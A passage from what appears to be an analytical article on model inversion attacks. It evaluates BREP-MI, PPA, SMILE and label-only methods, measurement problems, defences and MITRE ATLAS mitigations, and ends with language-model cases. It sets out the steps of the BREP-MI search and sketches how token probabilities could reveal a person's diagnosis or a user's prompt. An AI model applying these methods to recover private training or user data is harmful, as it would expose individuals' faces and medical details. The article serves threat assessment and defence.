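| PPA | Dog breeds | Animal faces | 81.98% | 74.58% |

The gap is smallest for dogs, which makes sense because the attack finds typical members of a class. Any typical beagle counts as a success for "beagle", but when the target is one particular man, it isn't enough to produce a typical man of about the right age.

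A control experiment supports the explanation. Ho and colleagues took PPA pictures that did not show the target and ran them through the second classifier, which still labelled 89.04% of them as the target. They also paired ordinary photographs of strangers with random targets, and the classifier matched only 0.94% of these to the paired target.

Gemini also makes mistakes. The researchers asked four people to judge each of 300 generated pictures and kept the 215 on which at least three agreed. Gemini accepted 95% of the pictures that people had accepted, but also 23% of those they had rejected, so if anything it accepts too many. In another comparison with human judgement, the standard test wrongly accepted 43.70% of failed pictures and Gemini 15.13%. The standard test's error is still large, but it is about half the 90% that Gemini's verdicts imply for PPA on ResNet-18, so how much the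 test inflates success depends on the judge and probably on the attack.

By this standard, the 2015 experiment holds up rather well. Its faces were small, grey and blurry, but human beings had to recognise them.

### Does the model have to memorise its training pictures?

*Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (Torp, Smith and Breuer, 2026) tested whether model inversion recovers faces because the model has memorised photographs. One of its two tests shuffled the names on FaceScrub so that each "person" was a random mixture of people. A large network learned 99.6% of the shuffled labels, which it could do only by memorising, yet the generated faces were much further from the training faces than usual. This is less surprising than it sounds, because a random mixture of people has no typical face to find, and it doesn't rule out a different attack extracting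 the memorised photographs.

In their second, more telling test, they deleted 97.8% of the pixels in every photograph before training the model, keeping those most useful for recognition. PPA still succeeded 59.2% of the time, compared with 63.4% for a model of similar accuracy trained on whole photographs. The model supplied enough information to tell one person from another, but it can't have supplied the missing pixels, so the generator must have filled them in from what it had learned about faces in general.

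Torp and colleagues then trained networks to rely more on patterns too faint for people to see, and PPA's success rate fell from 84% to 6.5%. However, such networks are easier to fool with tiny changes to an input. The gain in privacy may also be smaller than it looks, because the researchers used the standard kind of score. When Ho and colleagues re-examined an older defence, they found that it had lowered the standard score from 84.69% to 34.17%, but Gemini's score only from 28.68% to 25.09%.

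Liu and Zhu used a stricter test, in which both the target model and an independent evaluator must recognise the target. They adapted quantization, which stores a model's numbers at lower precision to save memory, to make inversion harder. With 4-bit numbers, the success rate of a black-box attack on a palmprint recogniser fell from 54% to 26%, and the recogniser's accuracy fell from 99.01% to 96.55%. Like the rounding defence of 2015, quantization makes the numbers the attacker sees coarser, but it also does this to the numbers inside the model.

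## What does an attacker need, and do the defences ATLAS lists remove it?

According to the ATLAS entry, an attacker needs access to an inference API and confidence scores. However, several published attacks work without scores, and all published attacks depend on information the attacker gets from somewhere other than the model. The table compares the entry with the main attacks, including BREP-MI, which Kahla and colleagues introduced in 2022.

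| Attack | Access | Output used | Side information |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATLAS entry | Inference API | Confidence scores | None stated |
| Warfarin, 2014 | Ability to run the model | Predicted dose | Patient's real dose and other features, priors, typical size of the model's errors |
| Survey trees, 2015 | Black-box or white-box | Predicted answer, plus path counts if white-box | Person's other answers, priors, error rates |
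| MI-Face, 2015 | Black-box or white-box | Score for the target | Target's label |
| PPA, 2022 | White-box | Gradients | Target's label, face generator |
| SMILE, 2025 | Black-box | Scores for all classes | Target's label, face generator, another face recogniser |
| BREP-MI, 2022 | Black-box | Label only | Target's label, face generator |

The entry mainly omits the items in the last column. A known label is usually the easiest of these to get, since face recognisers often return names. If one returns "person 17" instead, an attacker can still recover a face but won't know whose it is. Priors are often available from published statistics. A person's other features are harder to find, so the most likely attacker on a medical model is someone who already has a file on the patient, such as an insurer.

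Suitable public data is harder to get for some subjects than for others. Li and colleagues criticise most earlier face experiments for making such data too easy to get. In a typical set-up, 1,000 of the 10,177 people in the CelebA collection are private, and the attacker trains a generator on photographs of the others. The two sets of photographs therefore have the same source and cropping, a close match that a real attacker would rarely have. For SMILE, Li and colleagues used generators that anyone can download, trained on different photographs. Someone attacking a model trained on rare medical scans would probably have more trouble finding suitable data.

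Researchers also disagree about what counts as black-box access. *Model Inversion meets Cryptographic Fuzzy Extractors* (2025) classes the 2020 generator attack by Zhang and colleagues as black-box, but Liu and Zhu class it as white-box because its search uses the target model's gradients. A security team assessing the threat to its API should therefore check whether an attack needs gradients rather than rely on the black-box label.

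### How can labels replace confidence scores?

An attacker learns much less from a single label than from a score, but can use many labels together in place of a score. The deeper a picture lies inside a class, the larger the change needed to alter its label, so an attacker can measure how firmly the picture belongs to the class by changing it and watching the label.

BREP-MI, short for boundary-repelling model inversion, uses this idea to search among generated faces. The attacker changes the list of numbers from which the generator makes each face:

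1. Send generated faces to the model until it labels one as the target.
2. Pick random points at a fixed distance from that face's list, generate a face from each, and ask the model to label them.
3. Find the points that lost the target's label, and move the list away from them.
4. When every point keeps the label, increase the distance and test again.
5. Stop when the search no longer progresses, and keep the face that passed at the greatest distance.

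If the *N* test points lie in directions *u*₁ to *u*ₙ, the move in step 3 is

move = −(1/*N*) × (sum of *u*ᵢ over the points that lost the label)

Suppose the list has only two numbers, and the attacker tests one point each to the right, left, top and bottom. The left and bottom points, (−1, 0) and (0, −1), lose the label. Their sum is (−1, −1), which the attacker divides by four and reverses to get a move of (0.25, 0.25), up and to the right. This step needs no score, but it takes four queries. Real lists have hundreds of numbers and need more test points.

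Finding a starting face can be the hardest step for an attacker who sees only labels, because the model has to label that face as the target. An attacker who sees scores can start from a face that the model gives a 3% chance of being the target. Li and colleagues sent 20,000 generated faces to a recogniser trained on 8,631 people, and it never returned about 66% of those people (nearly 5,700) as a label. Doubling the number of faces barely helped, because the recogniser labelled most of the new ones as people it had already returned. Faces from a generator trained on more varied photographs matched more of the people. At $0.001 per call, 20,000 queries cost only $20, so for many targets the obstacle is finding a starting face rather than paying for queries.

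Liu and Zhu describe another label-only attack, which estimates the missing scores from the distance to the edge of the class, then trains a network to turn those estimates into pictures. LOKT, also label-only, uses the target model's labels to train a local imitation, which the attacker can then invert because they have full access to it. According to *Deep Learning Model Inversion Attacks and Defenses* (2025), LOKT beat earlier label-only attacks by more than 15% on several benchmarks.

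Liu and Zhu's October 2026 tests are the best recent evidence that hiding scores is not enough. They ran BREP-MI against a model that recognised people by their irises with 92.8% accuracy. The attack succeeded 63.33% of the time by the strict test they also used for palmprints. That test's independent evaluator is itself a classifier, so this figure may be inflated in the way Ho and colleagues found for faces.

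It is less clear how label-only attacks compare with stronger ones. *An Automated, Scalable Machine Learning Model Inversion Assessment Pipeline* (2025) reports that black-box attacks using generators can beat equivalent white-box attacks. Torp and colleagues reply that such comparisons used older white-box attacks on low-resolution images, and they expect newer white-box attacks to do better.

Some results described as label-only inversion also show very little leakage. In *Data-Free Model-Related Attacks* (2025), the attacker uses a generator to create a set of examples and, for a label such as "dog", picks one from that class at random. This would work even if the attacker learned nothing from the target model about its training pictures except the name of the class. According to the paper, a typical example can still be sensitive, such as one showing a rare medical condition.

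### The mitigations in the data file

The relationship records in MITRE's July 2026 data file link four mitigations to inversion. The website PromptRiskDB has an older copy of MITRE's list with only three, two of them under different names.

| ID | Current name | Name in the older list | Advice for inversion |
|---|---|---|---|
| AML.M0002 | Predictive AI Output Obfuscation | Passive AI Output Obfuscation | Show fewer results, use less specific classes, reduce numerical precision, use randomized smoothing |
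| AML.M0004 | Limit AI Service Query Volume and Rate | Restrict Number of AI Model Queries | Limit the number of queries in a given period |
| AML.M0024 | AI Telemetry Logging | AI Telemetry Logging | Use logs to help identify stolen data |
| AML.M0035 | AI Red Team | Not listed | Attempt an inversion, then fix the leaks |

Most of this advice is generic. MITRE uses the same text on output obfuscation, query limits and logging for membership inference and model extraction. Only the red-team advice, which MITRE added on 21 July 2026, is specific to inversion. In it, MITRE tells testers to try to reconstruct "sensitive records, attributes, or representative training information", a distinction the entry itself doesn't make.

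MITRE links another mitigation, which requires users to verify their identities, to the parent technique but not to inversion. The four it does link to inversion don't mention differential privacy by name, although the red-team advice recommends "privacy controls" and changes to the model. Liu and Zhu note that the most prominent defences against inversion work during training. MITRE may have had reason to be cautious about such defences, since the 2014 warfarin study found that adding enough noise to protect genotypes put simulated patients at greater risk.

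### Can hiding or changing the output prevent an attack?

Output obfuscation is the only one of the four defences that can completely remove a condition in the ATLAS entry. If an API returns no scores, MI-Face and SMILE can't run as designed, and in 2015 coarsely rounding the scores was enough to stop MI-Face on the simplest recogniser. But BREP-MI works without scores, and so do the warfarin and survey attacks, which use the prediction itself. The owner can't withhold the prediction without closing the service.

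To hinder a label-only attack, an owner has to change some of the labels, which makes the service worse. Liu and Zhu tested this on the iris model by adding Stealthy Shield Defense, which alters a model's output probabilities without retraining it. The defence reduced BREP-MI's success rate from 63.33% to 37.33% but did not stop the attack, and it lowered the model's accuracy from 92.8% to 87.6%.

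MITRE's advice to use less specific classes may be more effective where it is practical. If a door camera only needs to tell staff from visitors, its owner can replace the names with those two classes. An attacker then has no label to use in searching for a particular employee, a condition of the attack that the entry doesn't mention. The advice is useless for a service that has to identify individuals.

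Randomized smoothing has the model label many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. Small changes to the input are then less likely to affect the result, so an attacker learns less from each query. *Robust Privacy* (2026) uses a similar principle to surround each input with a neighbourhood in which the attacker can't use the released prediction to tell inputs apart. This targets the signal that both score-based and label-only attacks need. However, BREP-MI already samples farther away when nearby points all keep their label, so an attacker could presumably look beyond the neighbourhood, though this would take more queries or produce a blurrier face.

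This approach is also in tension with Torp and colleagues' finding that networks relying on faint, fragile patterns were harder to invert. Smoothing favours models whose outputs barely change when the input changes slightly. Both findings may hold, because Torp and colleagues tested an attacker with white-box access, while *Robust Privacy* concerns what an API reveals. But if an owner protects an API by training a more stable model, a stolen copy of that model might be easier to invert.

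### What do query limits and logs add?

Query limits make some attacks slower and others impractical. The table shows how long three attacks would take under a hypothetical limit of 1,000 queries a day. The query counts for the attacks on faces are from Li and colleagues, and the count for the 2015 survey attack is its maximum.

| Attack | Queries for one person | Time for one person | Queries for 50 people | Time for 50 people |
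|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLBMI, an earlier black-box attack | 80,000 | 80 days | 4 million | About 11 years |
| SMILE | 3,500 | 4 days | 52,500 | 53 days |
| Survey tree | 4 | Less than a day | 200 | Less than a day |

SMILE takes less work per person as the number of targets grows, because the attacker trains the local imitation only once. A query limit strict enough to stop it might also block an ordinary business customer. No workable limit would stop the survey attack. MITRE acknowledges in its general description of query limits that they "may not protect against attacks that require few requests" or against an attacker with an offline copy of the model. It also advises owners to watch for people who spread requests over several accounts. Identity checks would help with that, so their absence from the list of defences against inversion is a little odd.

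Logging can help a provider notice an attack and close the account, but it doesn't prevent anything by itself. Li and colleagues think older attacks on faces would be easy to notice because they send thousands of very similar pictures. That is reasonable, but they don't give a measured detection rate. SMILE may be harder to spot, since most of its queries for a single target are random faces. Four queries about a survey respondent would look like normal use. If the provider finds the attack only afterwards, it can warn the people affected but can't take back what the attacker has learned.

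MITRE recommends logging inputs as well as outputs, which creates another risk. A face recognition service that did this would store its customers' photographs, and a thief could copy them from the logs without inverting the model.

A red team can find a leak before an attacker does. The 2025 assessment pipeline is an attempt to automate such tests so that organisations can run them on many models. A test's usefulness depends on how the team judges success. For reconstructed faces, the team needs a stricter check than a second classifier. For attribute inference, it needs to compare results for people in the training data with results for people outside it.

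### Do the generative and agentic tags fit?

MITRE tags inversion as applying to predictive, generative and agentic AI. Some other entries have fewer tags. The entry on crafting adversarial data is tagged only as predictive, and the one on prompt injection, which smuggles instructions into a chatbot's input, only as generative and agentic. The broad tags on inversion may therefore be deliberate, but MITRE gives no evidence for them in the entry.

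The closest thing to a confidence score in a language model is a token probability. A token is a word or part of a word, and a language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next one. It first gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and then converts these into probabilities:

probability of token *i* = e^(logit of *i*) / (sum of e^(logit) over all tokens)

A classifier often uses the same formula, with classes in place of tokens. Some APIs return probabilities for the most likely tokens, while an ordinary chat window shows only the text.

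An attacker who can see token probabilities could in principle do to a language model what Fredrikson and colleagues did to the warfarin model. They could take a sentence such as "Mr. Jones was diagnosed with", try different illnesses as the next word, and see which gets the highest probability. Common illnesses would score well for anybody, so the attacker would have to repeat the test with other names. If a rare illness scored much higher for Mr. Jones than for other people, the model might have learned it from his record. This attack would fit all three sentences of the ATLAS entry.

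Token probabilities can also reveal the prompt, which is the text somebody has given the model. An attacker sends many of their own prompts, records the probabilities the model returns, and trains a second model to work out the prompt from them. They then apply the second model to probabilities produced by a prompt they can't see. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) surveys inversion from logits, citing 2024 work on language models by Morris and colleagues, and also reports prompt inversion for diffusion models, which generate images. However, a recovered prompt is not training data, so this evidence doesn't support the entry as MITRE worded it.

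Getting a chatbot to repeat memorised text is different again, because the answer itself contains the data and the attacker doesn't have to reconstruct it from scores. The attacker might type the opening of a private document and ask for the rest. The same survey separates such data extraction from prompt inversion in diffusion models. MITRE also has a separate entry, AML.T0057, for data leakage from language models. It links that entry to guardrails that filter personal information out of a model's answers, but doesn't link those guardrails to inversion.

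Whether these attacks count as model inversion depends on the definition. NIST (2025) published its taxonomy of attacks on AI partly to establish a common language, but other organisations still use the term differently. The NIST definition that HITRUST quotes covers representatives of a class. *Input Extraction*, a guide from the American policy research organisation RAND, instead applies "model inversion" to recovering what users submit, such as text queries, uploaded images and sensor readings, and treats the extraction of training data as a separate attack.

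| Attack on a language model | ATLAS | NIST | RAND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infer a fact in the training data from token probabilities | Yes | Doubtful | No |
| Recover a user's prompt from token probabilities | No | No | Yes |
| Make the model repeat memorised text | No, if it needs no scores | No | No |

RAND isn't entirely consistent, because its list of risks includes revealing that someone's data is in a dataset, which concerns training data more than a user's query. Liu and Zhu use "inversion" for both training data and users' inputs. A company that reads RAND's guide and then looks up inversion in ATLAS could easily protect the wrong data.

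The defences also fit generative AI poorly. MITRE currently describes output obfuscation as a measure for predictive AI only, though it includes logits among the outputs an owner might withhold. That leaves a chatbot's owner with query limits, logs and a red team, even though withholding token probabilities would be the obvious way to block the attack on Mr. Jones's record.

The case for the agentic tag is weaker still. If an agent used a face recogniser as a tool and passed its confidence scores to users, an attacker could run MI-Face through the agent, but the model being inverted would be the recogniser, which is predictive AI. The agent would only be a slower way to reach it.
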